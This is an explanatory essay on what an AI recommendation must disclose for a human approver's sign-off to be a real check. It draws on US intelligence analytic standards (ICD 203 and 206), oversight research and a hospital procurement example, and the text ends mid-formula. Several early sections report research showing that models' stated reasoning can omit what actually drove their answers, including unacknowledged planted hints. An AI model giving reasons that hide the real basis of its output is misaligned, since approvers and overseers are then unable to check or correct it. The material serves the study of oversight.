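# What an AI recommendation must disclose for human approval to mean anything

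## When does a human approval check an AI recommendation?

An AI recommendation is a proposal by an AI system that a person take, permit or refuse an action. For example, a bank's system might propose turning down a loan, a coding assistant might request permission to delete files, and a program that reads scans might suggest a biopsy. The approver is the person with authority to accept or reject the proposal before it takes effect. Organisations use approvers as a safeguard, expecting them to reject wrong recommendations and accept the rest.

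Whether a human approval checks an AI recommendation depends partly on disclosure, meaning what the approver is told about the basis for the recommendation. A disclosure can cover the recommendation's sources, the system's confidence, the assumptions it relied on and anything else that influenced the recommendation. US intelligence agencies already require their analysts to disclose similar information, and an AI system could easily provide it too. It is much less clear that reading it improves the approver's decisions.

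A hypothetical hospital needs new infusion pumps. Its purchasing manager gives an AI system bids from two suppliers, A and B, and three criteria: price, delivery record and length of warranty. The system recommends supplier A, with a paragraph of reasons under each criterion. But the bids were close, and A's happened to come first in the file. If B's had come first, the system would have recommended B and given equally sensible reasons. The order of the bids is a hidden consideration, which is a factor that changed the recommendation but does not appear in the reasons given for it, even if nobody meant to conceal it.

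A recommendation influenced by a hidden consideration can still be good, since supplier A might have been the better choice anyway. But suppose B's bid was better on the hospital's own criteria. The manager could find the problem with a counterfactual test: running the system again with one input changed (here, the order of the bids) to see whether the recommendation changes. Without such a test, the manager has only the stated reasons to rely on.

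### Stated reasons and what produced the answer

Many current AI models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. A reader naturally assumes each line helps cause the next.

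That may or may not be so. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match the factors that produced the output, and Barez and colleagues break it down into four requirements:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the steps and not from some ulterior factor.
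- Completeness: the text includes every critical cause, though it need not describe every internal operation.
- Soundness: the steps follow accepted standards of reasoning. They hold this one more loosely, because a model can reason badly and still report its bad reasoning accurately.

The hospital's recommendation fails on completeness, even if every sentence about supplier A's price and warranty is correct, because the order of the bids affected the answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this kind of failure. In faithful reasoning, information from the prompt reaches the answer only through the written reasoning. In unfaithful reasoning, some information also affects the answer directly, without appearing in the text.

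One explanation for why a model has a direct route to an answer is that it computes many things in parallel, while text has to present them one after another. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the work resembled a lookup table ("something near 36" plus "something near 60"), and it ran alongside features that calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and left out the lookup. Models also have several routes to the same result. When experimenters deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues concede that much of this mechanistic evidence comes from smaller models, but they expect the mismatch between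 explanation and computation to persist in larger ones.

Written reasoning still has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. For example, a model that cannot do a long calculation in one pass has to write out intermediate steps. Choosing between two short bids probably doesn't require this. That is a problem for approvers, because many of the recommendations they receive are more like choosing a supplier than doing a long calculation.

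The approver may also never see the chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide, its interface never returns the raw text. It returns a summary written by a different model, and on newer models it omits even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's interface doesn't return its models' reasoning text either, and according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers get only the final output by default, with summaries as an option. So the purchasing manager most likely reads the answer and the reasons inside it. Those reasons can reveal less than the chain of thought does. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in questions for 12 openly downloadable models. A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint's influence in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the answers.

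### A test for disclosure, with numbers

A disclosure gives approval meaning only if it makes the approver reject a larger share of bad recommendations (the detection rate) than of good ones (the false rejection rate). A disclosure that raises both rates equally makes the approver more cautious but no better informed.

Suppose the purchasing manager receives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are bad. Approving a bad one costs the hospital 50,000 euros in worse terms over the life of the contract. Refusing a good one costs 5,000 euros in staff time and delay. Correct decisions cost nothing. The table compares four ways of handling the 100 recommendations.

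| What the manager does | Bad ones rejected (of 10) | Good ones rejected (of 90) | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Total cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 500,000 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 2 | 18 | 20% | 20% | 490,000 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 450,000 |
| Rejects 10 after telling some of them apart | 6 | 4 | 60% | 4% | 220,000 |

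A high rejection rate does not prove that a manager's review is a real check. The manager who rejects 20 contracts at random lets 8 bad ones through (400,000 euros) and turns away 18 good ones (90,000 euros). Only the manager who rejects everything looks stricter, yet the random rejections save the hospital just 2% of the cost of having no review. The manager in the last row rejects half as many contracts and saves 56%.

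Random rejection saves a little here only because of the particular figures used. Each random rejection has a 10% chance of avoiding a 50,000-euro loss and a 90% chance of wasting 5,000 euros, so on average it saves 5,000 euros and costs 4,500. If only 5 of the 100 recommendations were bad, approving everything would cost 250,000 euros, while rejecting 20 at random would cost 295,000 on average.

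Psychologists have a standard tool for separating skill from caution. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone tells errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily that person reports an error given the same evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

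d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For the manager who rejects at random the two rates are equal and d′ is zero. For the manager who rejects 6 bad and 4 good recommendations it is about 1.95.

How cautious the approver ought to be is a separate matter. The best threshold, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, depends on how common the bad cases are and on what the two kinds of error cost. At the hospital, refusing is the cheaper choice whenever the probability p that a recommendation is bad satisfies

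p × 50,000 > (1 − p) × 5,000,

which works out at p above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Before reading anything the manager faces a probability of 10%, just over the line, and this is why rejecting everything beats approving everything. A useful disclosure moves that probability well below 9% for most of the good recommendations and well above it for most of the bad ones. A disclosure that leaves it at 10% for all of them has no value to the hospital, however much it contains.

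Accuracy alone does not show most of this difference. The manager who approves everything is right 90 times out of 100, and the manager who catches 6 of the 10 bad contracts is right 92 times. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI assistance for a related reason, which is that accuracy and agreement with the AI do not show whether a design has only changed how much evidence people require before deciding.

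The disclosure's value should also include only what it adds to the manager's own judgment. An experienced manager might catch 4 of the 10 bad contracts just from knowing the suppliers, while refusing 4 good ones. If the disclosure helps the manager catch 6 without refusing any more good ones, it is worth 100,000 euros. If the manager still catches only 4, the approval is still a limited check, but the disclosure has added nothing to it.

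### True, understood and usable

For a disclosure to have that effect, it must be true, and the approver must be able to understand it and act on it. A disclosure can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another. A statement that the system compared the bids on price, delivery and warranty is effectively untrue because it omits what decided the outcome. A line reading "rank instability under input permutation: 0.31" might be true but mean nothing to a purchasing manager. "The recommendation switches to supplier B if the bids are in the other order" is true and clear, but it changes nothing if the hospital has already signed, or if approving takes one click while refusing requires a written justification to a committee.

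The losses also compound. Suppose that for bad recommendations, the disclosure is true 80% of the time, the manager understands 70% of the true disclosures, and the manager is free to act on 60% of those they understand. The disclosure can then stop only about a third of the bad contracts, even though each figure seems tolerable on its own.

Research on human oversight supports much of this scheme, though it groups the requirements differently. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, hold that successful monitoring requires relevant information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must then have the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list causal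 power, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions as requirements for effective oversight. They warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work.

Both accounts focus mainly on the overseer. They mention the quality of the information, but an approver reading a language model's fluent reasons has more cause to doubt that they are true than an operator has to doubt a pressure gauge. No disclosure can meet the requirement of fitting intentions, because an approver who does not care whether supplier A is the right choice will approve the contract whatever the screen shows.

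### Twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) sets out twelve assumptions that organisations make when they expect too much of the people who oversee automated decisions. The EDPS considers these assumptions mistaken and illustrates each with a case. The paper synthesises existing cases and research and does not interpret the law. Some of the cases, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, are quite different from a person approving a recommendation at a desk.

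The two assumptions about the technology are that a system will only meet conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand control to a person when it meets something unusual. Either can be wrong, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence to an approver that a recommendation is sound. Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a British National Health Service scheme, missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks, and the patients had no reason to think their cases were unusual.

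Seven of the assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation leaves human judgment unaffected, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, and that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. They also assume that operators have the authority to decide and the means to override, that transparency and explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) challenges the first assumption with an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

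Formal authority to override an algorithm can have little effect in practice, as happened in Poland's employment service. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Better disclosure would have done little to remove these obstacles.

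The remaining three assumptions are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates the assumption about intentions. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS considers that staff had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory.

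The EDPS lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a mistaken assumption, because explanations clarify routine decisions but may not expose a system's limits in unusual ones. Yet it later recommends that system decisions be explainable. These positions are in some tension, but they are compatible if explanations help with some errors and hide others. In that case, an organisation cannot assume that adding explanations will improve oversight.

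The document also discusses VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess how much danger a person faces from domestic violence. According to an external audit, officers accepted what VioGén recommended 95% of the time. The EDPS rightly says this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgment was, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to answer them. The rate would be the same if 5% of recommendations were wrong and the officers overrode exactly those, or if they overrode 5% at random and caught only one wrong recommendation in twenty.

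## What do intelligence agencies require an analyst to disclose?

Like the hospital's purchasing manager, a president reading an intelligence report relies on whatever account of the evidence comes with the conclusion. Since 2007, US intelligence agencies have had common written rules for that account, which they adopted after an assessment of Iraq that was badly wrong.

### From the Iraq estimate to a written standard

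In October 2002 the agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". The United States invaded in March 2003, and no such weapons turned up. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a report of more than 500 pages on what had gone wrong. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the committee's finding that the judgments either overstated the intelligence reporting or were not supported by it. The committee also concluded, in a passage that OnTheIssues reproduces, that the agencies had failed to make clear to policymakers how uncertain the judgments were.

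The agencies drew conclusions that went beyond their evidence, and readers had no way to see this. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) gives two examples. The public was shown fabricated reports from an informant code-named Curveball and a disputed assessment of aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, while the dissenting views stayed classified. A disclosure rule directly changes only what readers can see, but it may also improve the conclusions, because an analyst who has to describe a weak source in writing is more likely to notice the weakness.

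In December 2004, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act*. Its largest change, the creation of a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies, was mainly a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its provisions on analysis owe more to the errors over Iraqi weapons. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) quotes a Senate staff member who worked on the Act and later explained that Congress included analytic standards and an ombudsman to address those errors. The Act also provides for regular reviews of finished reports. Reviewers should check whether analysts used all available sources and described their quality, expressed uncertainty properly, separated intelligence from assumptions, and included alternative analyses where appropriate (*50 USC 4031a*, OpenJurist).

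The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in June 2007 and revised it in January 2015. It has amended the directive twice since then without changing the standards themselves. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* as first issued in 2015, the head of the analytic standards group also served as the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The first amendment, in 2022, made the ombuds a separate post. The second requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year, following a law that CounselStack dates to December 2022. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists ICD 203, under a notice that the office is reviewing its policies for compliance with "Executive direction".

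The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards of "tradecraft", meaning the working practices of analysis. Under these standards, analysts should:

- describe the quality of their sources;
- explain their uncertainty;
- separate information from assumptions and judgments;
- assess alternatives;
- argue clearly and logically, which includes acknowledging significant contrary information;
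- explain any change from earlier judgments.

The remaining three standards concern relevance to the reader, accuracy and the use of visual information. Analysts may adapt all nine to a report's purpose and deadline, so a brief warning doesn't need everything that a long study does.

### Sources

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), a companion directive also from 2015, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. Because a citation doesn't show whether a source deserves trust, analysts must also write a source descriptor where it matters to a judgment, briefly explaining what makes the source more or less reliable. A descriptor can cover the age and completeness of the information, the source's access to it, and the source's expertise, motives or possible intent to deceive.

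ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses the sources as a group. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the key judgments, and where they conflict or meaningfully support each other. Suppose an AI system cites five news articles for a claim about a supplier, and all five repeat the same press release. In a good summary statement, the system would tell the purchasing manager that the claim has a single origin, because five endnotes would otherwise look like strong support.

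ODNI tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of citations and forbids adding background references only to show how much research they did. If a source could change or disappear, as a web page or a chat session might, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a further standard in December 2024 on citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

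In a crisis, analysts may send out a report without its full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. A policymaker who follows a situation for months can still use the later version. But this provision would not suit an approver, because a manager who has already signed a contract probably can't use sources that arrive afterward.

### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI is strictest about the language of probability. Most of the tradecraft standards set out what analysts "should" do, but an analyst who expresses a likelihood in words "must" use one of these two sets of terms:

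| Chance | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI discourages mixing the two sets, and analysts who do so must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

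The bands give readers and writers a common scale, but they can be too wide for an approval. With the costs assumed for the hospital, the manager should refuse any recommendation with more than about a 9% chance of being bad. "Very unlikely to be bad" covers chances on both sides of that threshold, such as 6% and 15%, so an approver with a threshold like this needs the number.

Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen or that a claim is true, while analytic confidence is how well founded the estimate of that chance is. Suppose a small supplier delivered 3 of its last 5 orders on time and a large one delivered 300 of its last 500. Going by these records alone, the next order has a 60% chance of arriving on time from either supplier, which counts as "likely". But one more late delivery would cut the small supplier's rate to 50% and the large supplier's only to 59.9%, so an analyst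 should have less confidence in the estimate for the small supplier.

Confidence depends on more than the number of cases. ODNI also mentions the quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. If the large supplier had compiled its own delivery figures, confidence in the 60% would fall, but the best estimate might stay the same.

ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI says this is to avoid confusion. For example, a manager who reads "We have high confidence that the pumps will probably arrive late" could take "high confidence" as strengthening "probably" and conclude that late delivery is almost certain. The compliant version is "The pumps will probably arrive late. We have high confidence in this estimate because it rests on 500 independently recorded deliveries." The separate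 sentence also leaves room for a reason, which the manager can check. Readers may still confuse likelihood with confidence, and ICD 203 does not define "high" or "low" confidence, although it does define "likely".

Analysts should also give the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information, gaps in their knowledge or the nature of the issue. The cause affects what a reader can do about the uncertainty. If the system is unsure about a supplier's stock because the bid doesn't mention it, the manager can phone and ask. If it is unsure whether a strike will close the port in May, a phone call won't help much, and the manager might prefer a supplier with a warehouse nearby.

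### Assumptions, alternatives and changes of view

Readers should be able to tell which sentences in a report convey the underlying information and which convey the analyst's assumptions or judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgment is a conclusion the analyst draws from the information and the assumptions together. "The bid promises delivery by 1 June" is information, "the factory will stay open" is an assumption, and "the pumps will probably arrive on time" is a judgment. If the analyst states all three in the same tone, a reader may mistake the assumption for an established fact.

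ODNI expects analysts to state an assumption only when it bridges a key gap in the information or is the linchpin of an argument, meaning that the conclusion would be overturned if the assumption failed. Analysts should also explain how their judgments would change if the assumption proved wrong. This limit on what they must disclose makes sense because a reader given forty assumptions may overlook an important one.

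An indicator is something observable that would change the judgment if someone detected it. For example, an analyst who judges that a country is not preparing to invade its neighbour might name the movement of field hospitals to the border as an indicator. Readers can check a linchpin assumption before they decide, then watch afterwards for indicators that would give them a reason to reopen the decision.

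Analysts should also identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly when uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have serious effects. For Iraq's aluminium tubes, one view was that they were for enriching uranium, and the main alternative was that they were for conventional rockets. Contrary information is evidence against the favoured view, whether or not it supports a particular alternative. Requiring both alternatives and contrary information is useful because a report could easily include a paragraph on alternatives and still omit the most awkward piece of evidence.

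Finally, analysts should say whether a major judgment is new, agrees with what they published before, or departs from it. If it departs, they should explain what new information or reasoning changed their minds. ODNI also wants them to tell readers about significant disagreements, such as those between two agencies.

### The hospital recommendation, rewritten

The original recommendation to the purchasing manager might have read, "Choose supplier A. Its price is competitive, its delivery record is good and its warranty is generous." All of that could be true, but it gives the manager little to question. The table uses invented figures to show what the system could add if it followed ICD 203 and ICD 206.

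| Added line | What the manager can now question |
|---|---|
| **Information and judgment:** "For 80 pumps, A's bid is 384,000 euros and B's is 392,000. My judgment is that A offers slightly better value." | Whether the prices match the bids and, separately, whether the judgment follows from them. |
| **Source quality:** "A reports its own delivery record: 7 of 10 orders on time. B's record comes from a regional purchasing group: 33 of 50 on time." | Whether A's figures deserve trust. If A miscounted a single late order, its rate is 60%, below B's 66%. |
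| **Likelihood:** "A will probably (55–80%) deliver all the pumps by 1 June." | Whether the hospital can cope with a 20–45% chance of late delivery. |
| **Confidence:** "My confidence in that estimate is low, because it rests on ten orders that nobody outside A has checked." | Whether to ask A for more records or for references from other hospitals before signing. |
| **Linchpin assumption:** "I assume that the hospital will buy at least 80 pumps. Below 80, A's price rises from 4,800 to 5,200 euros a pump, and B is cheaper at 4,900." | Whether the hospital really needs 80 pumps. |
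| **Contrary information:** "B's warranty lasts four years and A's lasts three." | Whether A's advantages outweigh the shorter warranty. |
| **Alternative:** "B is the better choice if a fourth year of warranty is worth more than about 100 euros a pump." | How the system weighed price against warranty. |
| **Indicator:** "If A asks for a later delivery date, reconsider B." | Whether A's latest messages already contain such a request, and whether to reopen the decision if one arrives. |
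| **Change:** "Last year I recommended B. A has since introduced a discount for orders of 80 or more." | Whether A has confirmed the discount in writing. |

The linchpin assumption may be the most useful line, because the manager might have relevant information that the system lacks. Suppose a ward is closing and the hospital needs only 70 pumps. A would then charge 364,000 euros and B 343,000, so following the recommendation would cost the hospital an extra 21,000 euros. The original version gave the manager no reason to mention the ward. The likelihood line is less useful for choosing between the two suppliers, since B's delivery record is about as good, but the manager might decide to keep the old pumps a little longer because of it.

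Even if all nine lines are accurate, they still leave out the order of the bids. The rewritten version does give the manager a hint, because it shows that the prices differ by only about 2% and that something minor could have decided the choice, but it doesn't identify what did.

An analyst can also be unaware of an influence, and so unable to disclose it in the report. To address this, ODNI requires analysts to use techniques that expose and reduce bias, and to stay alert to the influence of existing positions. For the purchasing manager, the closest equivalent is a counterfactual test.

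### Advocacy and enforcement

Intelligence analysts inform decisions, and ODNI forbids them to shape an assessment to promote a policy. An analyst might tell a minister that a supplier will probably deliver late, but would leave the choice of supplier to the minister. An AI recommendation proposes the choice itself, which depends on preferences as well as facts. Whether the pumps will arrive by 1 June is a question of fact, but whether a fourth year of warranty is worth 100 euros a pump depends on what the hospital wants. ICD 203 does not require analysts to disclose how they weigh one goal against another, so the line in the table that puts a price on the warranty goes further than the directive.

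The ban on advocacy also removes one motive for slanting a disclosure. Someone arguing for supplier A could follow the format and still choose a weak alternative, or mention only the contrary information that is easiest to dismiss. Some analysts do make recommendations. The International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts' *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026) treats sound recommendations as part of an analyst's mission, so making them is at least compatible with professional standards. But when an analyst recommends something, the approver has more reason to ask what the analyst left out.

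ICD 203 also depends on people to enforce it. ODNI reviews selected reports from across the agencies and sends its findings to Congress. Each agency runs its own reviews and trains its analysts, and an analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can go to the ombuds. Outsiders sometimes check as well. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined whether military intelligence centres trained their staff in ICD 203 and applied it.

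There is little evidence that these standards improve analysis, and much of it comes from asking analysts. In a 2021–2022 survey by ODNI, 87% of respondents across the intelligence community felt empowered to uphold ICD 203's principles, and 83% said their organisation encouraged them to raise concerns. Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, surveyed 108 intelligence professionals, who strongly endorsed every part of the directive. These results show that analysts approve of the standards, but they don't show whether readers make better decisions. Curlee and Feinberg judge the improvement modest. In their view, the directive mainly made it easier to compare different agencies' reports, and its ideas differ little from those that Sherman Kent, a founder of US intelligence analysis, published in 1949.

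Enforcement of ICD 203 weakened in 2026, though its text did not change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Will Ruger, ODNI's deputy director for mission integration, was on administrative leave. Under the directive, whoever holds that post runs the reviews and directly supervises the ombuds. In July the White House released a CIA note alleging that China's Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat President Trump. According to Curlee, the note had no date, no named office, no source descriptors and none of the required terms for likelihood.

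Curlee, a former CIA analyst, argues that the directive binds analysts but not the leaders who can suppress their work, and that the ombuds reports to a chain of command that may be the source of the pressure. The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Palmer (2026) reports in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* that Jay Clayton, who became director in August, wants to return ODNI to its traditional functions.

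An AI system could fill in every line of the hospital's table without such an organisation to review its work. Anyone who proposes holding AI systems to ICD 203 therefore needs to decide who will review them. At the hospital, somebody would have to record which deliveries the system called "likely" to arrive on time and check whether 55 to 80% of them did.

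## Do decision makers act on stated confidence and quality of evidence?

ICD 203 requires analysts to explain how uncertain they are, but the explanation is useful only if readers take it into account. A US president reportedly took one into account in 2007, and several experiments have examined how officials respond to statements of uncertainty.

### The Syrian reactor

In 2007, US intelligence agencies had reports that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) quotes the memoir of Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, on how he briefed President George W. Bush. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But the agencies could not find the other parts of such a programme, such as a reprocessing facility, so he told Bush that he could offer the judgment only "with low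 confidence". Bush said that his policy of pre-emptive attack required an imminent threat. According to Hayden, the low confidence made an attack very difficult to justify, and Bush decided against it.

If Hayden had given only the likelihood, Bush would have heard that the weapons programme almost certainly existed. The statement of confidence told him something else, and he apparently acted on it. This is one participant's recollection, though, and Bush had another reason to hold back. Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so the United States could keep watching at little cost. (Israel bombed the site later that year.)

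Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this decision with the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They judge that analysts had more reliable evidence about al-Kibar and agreed more about it, yet President Obama approved the Abbottabad raid. By then officials had run out of feasible ways to learn who was in the compound, and the occupants might leave at any time. Low confidence may therefore have mattered to Bush partly because he had time to wait.

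### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single "confidence level" mixes up three separate things:

- **Reliability of available evidence** is how far a judgment rests on facts about the case and not on the analyst's prior beliefs. A doctor might call a rare disease very unlikely just because it is rare. Another doctor might reach the same conclusion after a long series of tests. Both may be equally certain, but only the second has much evidence about this patient.
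- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely informed people could differ. Before the Abbottabad raid, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and money available. High responsiveness means low confidence.

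An estimate can do well on one of these and badly on another. Climate scientists have detailed simulations, but different models give substantially different results. Nobody has much solid evidence about whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, and reasonable people disagree, but another month of study probably wouldn't change their estimates.

Perhaps not all three should affect a decision. At the hospital, refusing a recommendation that has a 10% chance of being bad costs less on average than approving it. If the manager must decide today and cares only about the average cost, it makes no difference whether the 10% comes from ten past contracts or a thousand. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that the reliability of evidence has no direct role in classical decision theory. They argue for considering it mostly on ethical grounds, because many people think a government should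 not harm anyone without concrete evidence, however likely its suspicions are to be right. That argument applies better to a recommendation to cut off someone's benefits than to a choice of infusion pumps.

Responsiveness affects the average cost directly, because it determines whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the purchasing manager could ask other hospitals for references. There is an 80% chance that the references will lower the probability of a bad recommendation from 10% to 2%, and a 20% chance that they will raise it to 42%. Without references, the manager refuses, at an average cost of 4,500 euros. With them, the manager approves at 2% (an average cost of 1,000 euros) and refuses at 42% (2,900 euros), so the overall average is

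0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 2,900 = 1,380 euros.

The references are therefore worth up to 3,120 euros. If they could move the probability only to 9.5% or 10.5%, the manager would refuse either way, so the references would be worth nothing. If the system discloses only "10%", the manager can't tell which situation applies.

### An experiment with 223 officials

In August 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 officials at the US National War College, which teaches mid-career military officers and civilian officials. The response rate was 88%. About a third of the participants came from civilian agencies, and 12% were officers from other countries.

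Each participant read three proposals: a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot. The researchers set four factors at random in each scenario, which gave 16 versions of each. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a particular compound at either 60% or 75%. The analysts had either little or a lot of reliable evidence, their disagreement was either minimal or significant, and they either did or did not think that further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The two likelihoods were also 15 percentage points apart in the other scenarios.

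Participants then rated four statements on a seven-point scale: decision makers should approve the proposal, they should gather more information first, acting on the available information would be ethically problematic, and the action would be hard to defend to the public.

Likelihood, disagreement and responsiveness each had a statistically significant effect on support for action. The reliability of the evidence, which ICD 206's source descriptors are meant to convey, had the weakest result and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). If reliability had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 6% of the time. Reliability did significantly affect at least two of the four ratings, and its largest effect was on whether the action would be difficult to defend to the public. Officials may see weak evidence more as a problem for defending a decision than for making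 it.

Responsiveness affected willingness to delay at least twice as much as it affected any other rating. The table shows average support for gathering more information, where 7 is the strongest.

| | Analysts disagree minimally | Analysts disagree significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Further study could change the assessment | 5.19 | 5.32 |
| Further study is unlikely to change it | 4.31 | 5.01 |

Support for delay dropped clearly only when analysts broadly agreed and also expected to learn little more. It averaged 4.31 in that case, significantly lower than 5.19 and 5.01 (both p < 0.001). Those two averages did not differ significantly from 5.32 (p = 0.53 and p = 0.10). Friedman and Zeckhauser infer that officials first ask whether waiting would produce useful information and, if it wouldn't, still hesitate when the analysts disagree.

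The first step fits the hospital's arithmetic. The second is harder to justify, because waiting gains little if nobody's view will change. Perhaps some participants doubted the analysts' statement, or thought they could learn something by asking about the disagreement. Before the Abbottabad raid, for example, Obama asked the CIA's deputy director why his estimate was so low, and the deputy director explained that the errors over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

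The experiment shows that officials respond to statements about confidence, but it doesn't show that the statements improve their decisions. The scenarios had no correct answers, so we can't calculate a detection rate or a false rejection rate. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn that a survey cannot reproduce the pressures of a real decision, and that the effects may differ in size when the decision is real. Participants read the statements in a short paragraph with few distractions, whereas a busy purchasing manager might skip them.

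A second survey tested whether people who make estimates can tell the three kinds of confidence apart. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 people recruited online, with no special expertise, to estimate the chances of political events and rate each kind of confidence from 1 to 5. Respondents gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the ratings differed in consistent ways from question to question. For example, respondents thought they had unusually good evidence about whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election and that further study was unlikely to change their minds, but also that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree. The survey did not test whether these ratings were right.

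### Numerical probabilities and overconfidence

Intelligence agencies have long worried that precise probabilities might mislead readers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. When participants evaluated decisions using other people's probability assessments, numbers made them less willing to support risky actions and more receptive to gathering information. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, numbers magnified their overconfidence, particularly among those who were already poor at estimating.

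Reading numbers may therefore be safer for an approver than producing them is for an adviser, though the numbers again change only how cautious readers are.

Overconfidence, which means assigning more certainty to judgments than their accuracy justifies, was very common in a much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials at four military colleges, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

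Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − x)²,

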